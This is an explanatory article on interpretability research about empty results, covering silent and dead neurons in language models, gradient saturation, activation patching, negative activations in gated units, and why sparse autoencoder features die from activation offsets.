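# What Failed or Empty Interpretability Results Reveal About a Neural Network

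## What counts as an empty result, and what can cause one?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into an output. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, change some of them to see what happens, or search for inputs that increase them. These methods often return nothing. For example, a neuron outputs zero on every input, the gradient that should identify the important pixels vanishes, removing a component doesn't change the output, or an image meant to show what a neuron responds to contains only grey or static. An empty result can be an exact zero, a value too small to tell from zero, or an image without recognizable content.

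### Units, activation functions and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers (the weights), sums the products, adds another learned number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero.

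A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to an input or a weight, meaning how much the output changes per small change in that input or weight. Training computes the slope of the network's error with respect to every weight, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

An input can affect a unit even when the gradient with respect to that input is zero. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the total inside the ReLU is 4, so the unit outputs 4. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is 2, so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the total is −3 and the unit outputs 0. Raising x₁ by 0.1 brings the total only to −2.8, so the output stays at 0 and the gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to the weights is also zero, so this input doesn't contribute to updating them during training.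 But raising x₁ from 1 to 3 brings the total to 1, and the unit then outputs 1.

Most current language models use smoother functions. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines GELU(z) as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is a rounded ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative totals. Swish, or SiLU, has a similar shape and multiplies z by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At z = −3, where ReLU gives exactly 0, GELU gives about −0.004 and Swish about −0.14. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, went a step further and gave each unit two weighted sums, one of which passes through the activation function and then multiplies the other. With Swish in that place the function is SwiGLU:

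SwiGLU(gate, in) = Swish(gate) · in

Shazeer found that the gated versions predicted missing text somewhat better than ReLU did, but did not explain why. SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated variant, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

Exact zeros hardly occur in models with Swish-gated units, so calling a unit "inactive" requires a threshold. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated unit can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, a gate of 4 multiplied by a second sum of −5 gives about −20. They also found neurons for which the small negative values of Swish make a real difference, so treating Swish as a smooth ReLU can mislead. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold by its effect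 on performance in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They kept only the largest activations in each vector, set the rest to zero, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which the model retained at least 99% of its performance. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H uses a squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of the model's feed-forward activations are exactly zero.

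### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through their layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Each unit in a feed-forward block has an output vector, which the block multiplies by the unit's activation and adds to the stream, so a unit with zero activation adds nothing.

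Attention blocks move information between tokens. For a given token, an attention head computes a score for that token and for each earlier one, then uses the softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all these tokens. With two tokens scoring 10 and 0, the weights are about 0.99995 and 0.00005. Lowering the 10 to 9 changes the larger weight by less than 0.0001, but lowering it to 0 reduces that weight to one half. A function is saturated in a flat region like this one, where its gradient is close to zero even if a large change in the input would change the output substantially.

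### Tools that can come back empty

The simplest tool is a recording of activations over a dataset. A unit is *silent* on a dataset if it outputs zero on every input in it. Strictly, a *dead* unit outputs zero on every training input and so receives no gradient, but many papers use "dead" for both.

Gradient attribution scores each part of an input by its gradient, often multiplied by the input's own value. In the ReLU example, x₁ = 1 gets a score of zero.

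Ablation and activation patching intervene in the network. Ablation removes a component's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces it with the value the component takes on another input. For instance, researchers can copy an activation from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If M is the output score, a the original activation and δ the change, the effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat measuring this effect directly as the gold-standard causal test, but it takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching,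 which estimates the effect as the gradient of M times δ and scores all components on a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass. In the ReLU example, patching x₁ from 1 to 3 changes the unit's output by 1, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 × 2 = 0. This empty result is a false negative, because the patch does change the output.

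Feature visualization builds an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image along the gradient to increase the activation. Without further constraints, this usually produces high-frequency static, which the article links partly to the way some image networks downsample their inputs. The unit responds strongly to this static, so the result is empty only in the sense that a person can't interpret it.

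Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. Networks appear to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, by overlapping them, so single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*:

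z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one dictionary feature. A feature that never activates is dead, and it tends to stay dead because its encoder weights get no gradient.

### Tool, dataset or network

An empty result can have three causes. In a *tool failure*, something happened in the network on the inputs the researcher ran, but the measurement missed it. In a *dataset gap*, nothing happened on those inputs, but something would happen on others the network could receive. In a *network fact*, nothing would happen on any input the network could receive.

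Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens of English encyclopedia text through a language model and one ReLU unit reads zero throughout.

A unit may show zero activation because it fires only on the opening tokens of a passage and the recording script skips those tokens, which would make the zero a tool failure. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that activate only at the first few positions. They also left the begin-of-sentence token out of one analysis because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

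The unit may also show no activity because it responds to chess notation and the million tokens sampled contain none. The recording is correct, and the unit would have activated on a sample that included chess notation.

An empty result can also occur because the unit cannot fire. Many transformers normalize the vector that enters a feed-forward block, which fixes its length at √d for a vector of d numbers (any learned rescaling can be folded into the unit's weights and bias). With d = 400, the length is 20. If the unit's weight vector has length 1.5, the weighted sum can never exceed 1.5 × 20 = 30. With a bias of −40, the total never rises above −10, so no text can turn the unit on. In a less extreme case, which is probably harder to recognize, some vector would turn the unit on, but the earlier layers never produce it.

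A silent neuron's recorded activations are all zeros, whatever the cause. Voita and colleagues could not tell whether the silent neurons they found were permanently off or responded to patterns too rare to appear in their collection of over 20 million tokens.

Researchers who look for a particular concept in a sparse autoencoder often find no feature for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible explanations. The model may not represent the concept in the form the researcher has in mind, which would be a fact about the network. The autoencoder's training data may have been too narrow. Or its dictionary may have been too small, which is a limit of the tool. The paper cites evidence for the training-data explanation in one case, the refusal of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on general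 pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusal, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

The choice of dataset can also distort a result without emptying it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that one neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a different meaning on each of three datasets, judging by the sentences that activated it most strongly. If an active neuron's apparent meaning depends that much on the dataset, finding no activity on one dataset is weak evidence until someone has tested others.

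The three causes overlap, because a tool may fail only on networks with a certain property. Simon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with identical settings on several models. Almost no features died on the language model GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Those dead features are a tool failure, since subtracting the average activation beforehand cut the dead share at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. But the failure also reflects a property of AlphaFold3, whose activations have a large part that barely changes from input to input. The researchers measure this with the offset γ, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Similarly, Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearity in the part of the network after the patched component,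 so a large error indicates that this part responds to the patch in a strongly nonlinear way. A failure supports such inferences only after someone has established why the tool fails. Until then, a high count of dead features could just as easily be due to a badly chosen setting.

### Inactive, without effect, unable to learn

"Dead" often stands for several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, note that the word has been used both for a unit that is zero everywhere it has been sampled and for a unit that cannot turn back on. The word usually also implies a third claim, that the unit makes no difference to the output.

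Whether a unit counts as *inactive* depends on which inputs are tested, and the number of inputs matters a great deal. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, only 3% of units were nonzero on an average token, but 95.6% were nonzero on at least one token in a batch of 8,192.

Saying that a unit has no effect compares the network as it ran with the same network given a different value at that unit. Setting a ReLU unit to zero when it is already at zero changes nothing, so this ablation adds no evidence to the recording. Patching in a positive value from another input does test the unit's effect. The zero itself can also matter. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode the absence of a concept, meaning that the concept's presence lowers their activation. An image classifier can gain evidence for "Irish setter" from the absence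 of snouts typical of other breeds, and when such a snout does appear, the drop in activation carries the information. A recording made after the ReLU hides part of this drop, because a strongly suppressed total of −3 and an idle total of −0.01 both become 0.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a comparison of neuroscience and machine learning, reports that removing a single neuron usually has little effect on a network's accuracy, and that a neuron's selectivity for one class of input is a poor guide to its importance. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was idle, because other components may compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which removing one component activated later, normally dormant components that made up for the loss.

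Whether a unit is *unable to learn* depends on its gradients over the whole of training, so being inactive on one batch does not establish it. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 12.5% of units were off in the first training batch, and nearly all of those later turned on. In the first layer, 3% were off in that batch, and almost none later turned on. They tentatively explain that training changes the earlier layers, which shifts the inputs of the later ones and can push a unit back above zero without any change to its own weights. A highly active unit can also be unable to learn. For example, a sigmoid unit whose output is close to its upper limit of 1 has almost no gradient.

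A network can go on learning through its other weights even when one unit is truly stuck, so a stuck unit by itself is little evidence about the rest of the network. But *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) cites studies of continual and reinforcement learning that attribute some cases of plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to adapt to new tasks, to the accumulation of dead units. Counting silent units is not enough to test that claim, because it is about the network as a whole.

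## Is a neuron that never fires really unused?

### How a ReLU unit dies in training

A ReLU unit can permanently stop firing after a single training step. Suppose a unit has one input x, which ranges from 0 to 2 over the training data, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, so it outputs between 0.1 and 1.1. Training then reaches an example with x = 2 on which this output is far too high, and the slope of the error with respect to the output is 3. The slope is therefore 3 × 2 = 6 with respect to the weight and 3 with respect to the bias. Each slope is multiplied by the learning rate to give the size of the step. If the learning rate is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.6 to −0.1 and the bias by 0.3 to −0.2. The ReLU now receives −0.1x − 0.2, which lies between −0.4 and −0.2 for every x in the data, so the unit always outputs 0.

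From then on the ReLU returns zero on every example. The gradient for the weight and the bias is zero whenever the total is negative, so later training steps leave both unchanged, however large the network's error is. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same example would have left the weight at 0.44 and the bias at 0.07, and the unit would have stayed active.

A dead unit can still start firing again if other parts of the network change. Wild and Anderson's last-layer units turned on again, probably because the earlier layers had changed. Units in the first layer of an image network can't recover this way, because their inputs are the pixels themselves, which training doesn't change. Many optimizers also use momentum, which repeats part of the previous steps, so a dead unit's weights keep moving for a while after the gradient has vanished. But they continue in the same direction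 as before, which is usually the one that made the unit stop firing.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* tracks these deaths among 3,904 convolutional filters, each treated as one unit, in ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The number of inactive units rises suddenly early in training, and more units die when the learning rate is high. The paper attributes this to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is partly random, and so are the changes it makes to the weights. These changes, which are larger at a higher learning rate, can move a live unit's weights to values at which the unit is silent on every example. The gradient is then zero, so the weights stop changing. Units are therefore more likely to die than to revive, and silent units would probably accumulate even if silence did nothing to reduce the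 error.

Some training objectives push units towards inactivity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on the size of their activations, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The penalty lowers positive activations but cannot raise an activation that is already zero. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of units stayed at zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties increased that share. In preliminary tests, measures to reduce the number of inactive units looked likely to improve these models further, which suggests at least some of those units were wasted capacity.

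### Silent units in the OPT models

The best-known count of silent units in language models comes from Voita and colleagues, who studied OPT, a family of models with ReLU units and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. For each feed-forward unit, they recorded only whether its activation was zero. This requires just forward passes, and they loaded the models one layer at a time so they could use a single graphics processor. They used over 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, legal documents, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

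In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units never fired. Larger models had more of these silent units, and their other units fired less often. Nearly all the silent units were in the first half of the network. The layers with the most silent units were also the ones where the other units fired least often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers have more units than concepts to represent. Early layers mostly deal with shallow patterns such as individual words, and these are limited in number, so a large model can give many of them a unit of their own. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the units, so every unit is in use. The units that do fire fit this explanation. In the largest model, the researchers found 5,351 token detectors, which are units that fire almost only on one to five particular tokens and almost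 always when those tokens appear. Each detector usually covered variants of one word, such as its capitalized form.

This plausibly explains why early units fire rarely, but it doesn't show how many of the silent ones are permanently off. A feed-forward layer of the largest model has 36,864 units, so if 70% are silent, that is almost 26,000 units in one layer. No layer of that model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens. It would be surprising if all 26,000 responded only to rare inputs, but there are so many possible combinations of words that the count alone can't rule it out.

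### What silence on N tokens proves

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction p of all tokens, and a researcher samples N tokens independently. The chance that the unit stays silent on all of them is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

This chance falls to 5% when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3. If the unit stays silent on N tokens, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fires on fewer than 3/N of all tokens. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

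| Tokens sampled | 95% upper bound on the firing rate | Chance that a unit firing once per million tokens stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 37% |
| 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | about 2 in a billion |
| 10 billion | 1 in 3.3 billion | practically zero |

For the OPT models, the upper bound on the firing rate of a neuron never seen to fire is once in 6.7 million tokens. A neuron at that rate would still fire about 15,000 times in 100 billion tokens of text, which is enough for training to have shaped it.

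The number of silent units tells us something that no single unit can. A unit that fires at the bound rate of once in 6.7 million tokens, or more often, has at most a 5% chance of staying silent. Even if all 36,864 units in a layer fired that often, only about 1,800 would be silent on average. So if almost 26,000 are silent, roughly 24,000 or more must fire less often than the bound rate, or never.

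Both calculations are weaker for real text because its tokens are not independent. A unit that responds to chess notation may fire fifty times in one article about chess and never in the next thousand articles. Suppose the 20 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each. The rule of three then applies to documents, so a unit that fired in none of them could still be active in up to 3 in 10,000 documents. If it fires fifty times in each such document, its rate per token could be as high as 0.0003 × 50/2,000, or about 1 in 133,000, which is fifty times the bound for independent tokens. More generally, if a unit fires k times on average in the documents where it fires, the bound for N tokens is 3k/N.

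The bound also applies only to text drawn in the same way as the sample. For example, a sample of twenty million tokens without any Tamil can't be used to bound how often a unit fires on Tamil.

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders face the same problem, since many dictionary features respond to rare subjects. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the share of features silent in a single batch a noisy measure, because it often marks rare features as dead. The paper's main count therefore uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, and is reported with a recovery rate, the share of features silent in one window that fire in the next. The same check would suit ordinary neurons. If many of the silent neurons fire in a fresh sample of the same size, most of them were probably rare, and if almost none do, the case for calling them dead is stronger.

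Searching for an input that activates a unit can reveal more than sampling does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. A model could then use these descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents had examples to work from because those neurons were already active. A completely silent unit provides no examples, and if it is a ReLU unit, there is no gradient to follow either. Only a calculation from the weights, like the earlier one where the total could never rise above −10, shows that a unit cannot fire at all.

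### Silent units in newer models

Some recent models still produce exact zeros. About 93% of feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H are zero, and *BitSparse* reports that this share never fell below 91.8% across 256 batches. These figures are averages over all units, so they would look the same if every unit fired on about 7% of tokens. The paper also reports that the share of zeros in a small model with squared ReLU units rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

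For smooth activation functions, "silent" needs a new definition. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a unit as dead if the output of its activation function stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. They ran five datasets of questions, reviews and comments through several models and examined the first, middle and last blocks. In the first block, this was the share of dead units:

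| Model | Activation function | Dead units in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU (exact zeros) | 23% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Swish, gated | 0.05% |
| Mistral-7B | Swish, gated | 0.02% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | Swish, gated | 0% |

In the middle and last blocks, less than 0.4% of each model's neurons counted as dead. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits changed the share of dead neurons by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so the dead neurons in OPT and Phi-2 are not just close to the threshold.

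The gated models may really have almost no dead units, but the definition of "dead" could explain part of this result. Swish gives values below −0.1 for any total between about −3.5 and −0.23, so a unit whose total always stayed between −3 and −1 would count as alive. A ReLU unit with the same totals would always output 0. For GELU, the range is about −1.5 to −0.25. The threshold can also make an active gated unit count as dead, because it ignores the unit's second sum. For example, a unit with a gate value of 0.05 and a second sum of 40 has an output of 2. These models also differ from OPT in their training data and much else, so the table doesn't show that gating keeps units alive.

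### Information below zero

Many interpretability tools treat a unit with a negative total as off. In a ReLU network, this is correct for the unit's output. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in models with smooth activation functions in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They focused on units whose totals over ordinary text are distributed very differently from a bell curve. These units tend to give widely different totals to inputs that are almost alike.

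In one unit of Pythia 1.4B, a model with GELU units, the researchers examined the ten most strongly separated pairs of tokens. In eight of these pairs, both totals were negative but different. GELU turns a total of −0.75 into −0.17 and a total of −3 into −0.004. A researcher who records only positive activations would record nothing for either total, even though the next layer receives two different values.

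To find out whether the models use this difference, Kong and colleagues set only the negative totals to zero in the units with the most unusual distributions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, doing this to 2% of the units in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. The same change in randomly chosen units raised perplexity far less.

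They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. Changing 1% of the units caused a large drop in accuracy. As a control, they changed enough of the least unusual units to raise perplexity by the same amount, which required changing 20% to 50% of each layer. Grammatical accuracy barely changed, so grammar probably didn't suffer only because the model had become worse in general. The early layers mattered most. But the effect is strong only in a small, selected group of units, so it is weak evidence that a typical unit's negative values matter much by themselves.

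Small negative values can still add up over thousands of units. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, studied ten gated models and called a gate closed when its total is zero or below. At any given token, 62% to 83% of gates were closed. In most of the units they examined, the output vector points partly along the direction that the second sum measures. Such a unit strengthens that direction in the residual stream when its gate is open and weakens it when the gate is closed, as Gerstner and Schütze had described for single neurons. For example, with a gate total of −1 and a second sum of 2, Swish gives −0.27 and the unit outputs −0.54, so it subtracts a little from the direction instead of adding to it. On average, the feed-forward block as a whole cancels 15% to 46% of a direction in its input, but individual directions vary widely, and a fifth to a third of them grow instead.

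Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually flattening the negative part of its activation function to zero. At the start, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other's contributions to the residual stream. The average cosine between these contributions was −0.184, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. After the change it was +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same amount of training with the ordinary activation function. Removing the negative values also made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

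But two runs that trained small models of 51 million parameters from scratch without the negative region showed no clear loss of performance. So a network that has learned with these leaks depends on them to some extent, though it may have done just as well had it never had them. This dependence is what matters to a researcher who finds a closed gate in an existing model, because the unit still takes part in the computation, even if its own share is too small to notice.

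### Positive and negative activations with separate meanings

A gated unit's large negative activations may have their own meaning, so Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

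*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of what a one-sided recording would miss. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its second sum is negative, so all of its strong activations are negative. Any positive activations come from a closed gate, where Swish never goes below −0.28, multiplied by a negative second sum. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

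Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also support the return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs on each token. This model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in these blocks in every forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range.

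This seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that removing most of the weak activations did little harm. One possible explanation is that a slightly negative gate value can be multiplied by a large second sum, which makes the product large enough to be kept. The models also differ, and a small rise in average error could hide a larger loss in one ability, such as grammar. Nobody seems to have run both interventions on the same model.

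The 92.2% is the share of activations the researchers removed on one token, and they removed a different set on the next, so it is not a share of unused neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, reports the same kind of measurement for 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The falling share agrees with Szatkowski and colleagues' finding that tolerance for zeros tends to increase with model size. None of these measurements shows that a model could do without any particular neuron on every token.

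### Removing silent units

Silent ReLU units are obvious candidates for pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller), because deleting them changes nothing on the data where they are silent. But deleting them may not be safe on other data, because units that are silent on ordinary data can respond to unusual inputs, including triggers deliberately planted in the network.

Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, tested what happens to rarely needed content when a network loses its little-used units. They trained small ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of content made from simple images. Then they moved the networks to a setting where two kinds remained common, one became rare and two disappeared. While training continued, an automatic rule scored each unit by how much the layers above used it, and removed units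 that scored too low. Although the rule had no access to the labels, the units it removed had disproportionately served the content that had disappeared.

In a second version, Jin and Li put low-scoring units to sleep instead of deleting them. A sleeping unit keeps its weights but takes no part in the computation. Every 100 training updates, the rule calculates how much the layer above would use the unit on the latest batch, and wakes it if the result is at least average for its layer. Accuracy on the rarely used content was 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points higher than with deletion when they trained with Adam, a common optimizer, and 1.2 to 2.2 points higher with plain gradient descent. Sleeping units woke ten to twenty times more often on the tasks that needed them.

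The units in this experiment were little used, not completely silent, and the networks were tiny. A large language model might have enough redundancy among its units to lose a few without harm, or it might hold far more rare content that pruning would remove. Still, the experiment shows that a unit can look useless because the data have changed, while its weights hold something the network needs later. A researcher who prunes silent units can therefore save their weights and check periodically whether new data would activate the units.

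## Why do so many features of a sparse autoencoder never activate?

Unlike a silent neuron, a dead dictionary feature isn't part of the network under study. A researcher trains the autoencoder afterwards, on activations recorded from the network, and chooses how many features the dictionary has. Dead features are common. Simon and colleagues put their share at 50% to 95% for many networks, especially in biology and vision. A mostly dead dictionary usually has some cause other than the network having few concepts, which is what it might suggest if each feature stood for one concept.

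### Two ways for a feature to die

For an activation vector x, the encoder gives feature i a score, called its pre-activation:

aᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ

Here wᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights, cᵢ is its own bias, and b is a bias vector that all features share. After a ReLU, a top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder builds the reconstruction x̂ from the scores that remain.

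A feature is dead if, on every input, its score is either negative or too low to rank among the k largest. With n = 8,192 features and k = 64, the default in Simon and colleagues' experiments, at least 8,128 features are off on any given input.

The ranking can also keep a feature off on a particular input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a top-k autoencoder can't switch on a new feature without switching another one off. A feature that fires on "shovel" may therefore stay off on "yellow shovel" only because features for "yellow" score higher.

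### How an offset silences features

Simon and colleagues found that, in the models with many dead features, most of those features were dead before the first training step. They had expected dead features to accumulate as training went wrong.

Suppose the first number in every activation vector is close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder starts with random weights and zero biases. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 on the first number, that number adds 10 to the feature's score on every input. The other numbers together typically change the score by only about 1, so the feature fires on everything. If the weight is −0.01, the first number subtracts 10 instead, and the feature never fires. Only features whose weight on the first number is very close to zero respond to what the input contains.

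In general, let μ be the mean of the activations. With the biases at zero, a feature's score is the sum of two parts:

aᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first part is a constant shift, and the second varies with the input. The offset γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ compares their sizes, where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the activation's d numbers and the bars denote length.

γ determines the share of features that start out dead. Each wᵢ begins as a random unit vector, so its dot product with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features. The signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, so the shifts are γ times as spread out as the signals.

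A feature with a negative shift survives if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Among N inputs, the largest signal is roughly C standard deviations above zero, where C is the level that one normal draw in N exceeds:

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. A feature is dead if its shift is lower than −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of features below it:

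P(always negative) = Φ(−C/γ)

The width d cancels out, so the formula is the same for narrow and wide models.

For example, if d = 400, ‖μ‖ = 100 and ‖σ‖ = 20, then γ = 5. The shifts have a standard deviation of 5, and the signals have a standard deviation of 1. The largest signal in 100,000 inputs is about 4.26, so a feature with a shift of −3 fires occasionally and one with a shift of −6 never does. About 20% of features, or Φ(−0.85), have a shift below −4.26 and so never fire.

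More data would activate few of these features. At γ = 5, increasing the number of inputs from 10,000 to a million lowers the predicted share that never activate only from 23% to 17%. By contrast, a neuron that responds to chess notation activates as soon as it receives the right text.

A top-k autoencoder sets a higher bar, since a score above zero isn't enough. When γ is large, almost the same k features have the highest scores on every input. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n features exceed, which lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average shift. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The share of features that never reach the top k, including those that are always negative, is

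P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

| Offset γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | approximation too rough |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| towards infinity | 50% | 99.2% |

When the offset is very large, the sign of the shift alone determines whether a score is ever positive, and only the 64 features best aligned with the mean ever fire.

### Does the offset predict death in real models?

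On artificial data with a chosen γ, the number of dead features rose steadily with γ, and the share of always-negative features closely followed the formula. Simon and colleagues then measured γ and the initial death rate for 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for always-negative features and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order. The researchers did not fit the formula to these data, so the correlations strongly support it, though there could also be other causes.

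The formula also explains why GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 differ. GPT-2 has an offset below 1, while AlphaFold3 has one of about 15. For AlphaFold3's offset, the formula predicts that 98% of features will be dead at the start of training, which matches what the researchers found. Layers of the same model can differ just as much. In ESM3, a protein model, identical training left more than 80% of features dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

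A few tokens with very long activation vectors distort γ by inflating σ, which makes the offset look small, even though a token's length doesn't affect how the features rank on it. The researchers therefore normalized each token's vector before measuring γ. Without this step, layers of the image model DINOv3-7B with a higher measured γ actually tended to have fewer dead features (a correlation of −0.61).

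The formula predicts too many always-negative features when extreme signals are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations from zero, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula predicts that a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but such a feature still fires occasionally on this layer.

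### Why training revives only some of them

If the shared bias b equaled μ, the shift would disappear, and training can in principle move b there. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with γ = 20, once with b trainable and once with b frozen.

Features that had positive scores but never reached the top k revived within about 200,000 steps in both cases. At first, the features best aligned with the mean fire on every input and grow very active, because together they have to reproduce the whole mean. Once they have done so, their activations shrink, which lowers the score needed to reach the top k and lets other features activate. Always-negative features get no gradient of their own, so only a change in b can revive them. With b frozen, they stayed dead. With b free, they revived so slowly that some were still dead after 2 million steps. At that point, 75% to 90% of all features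 were still dead when γ was 30 or more.

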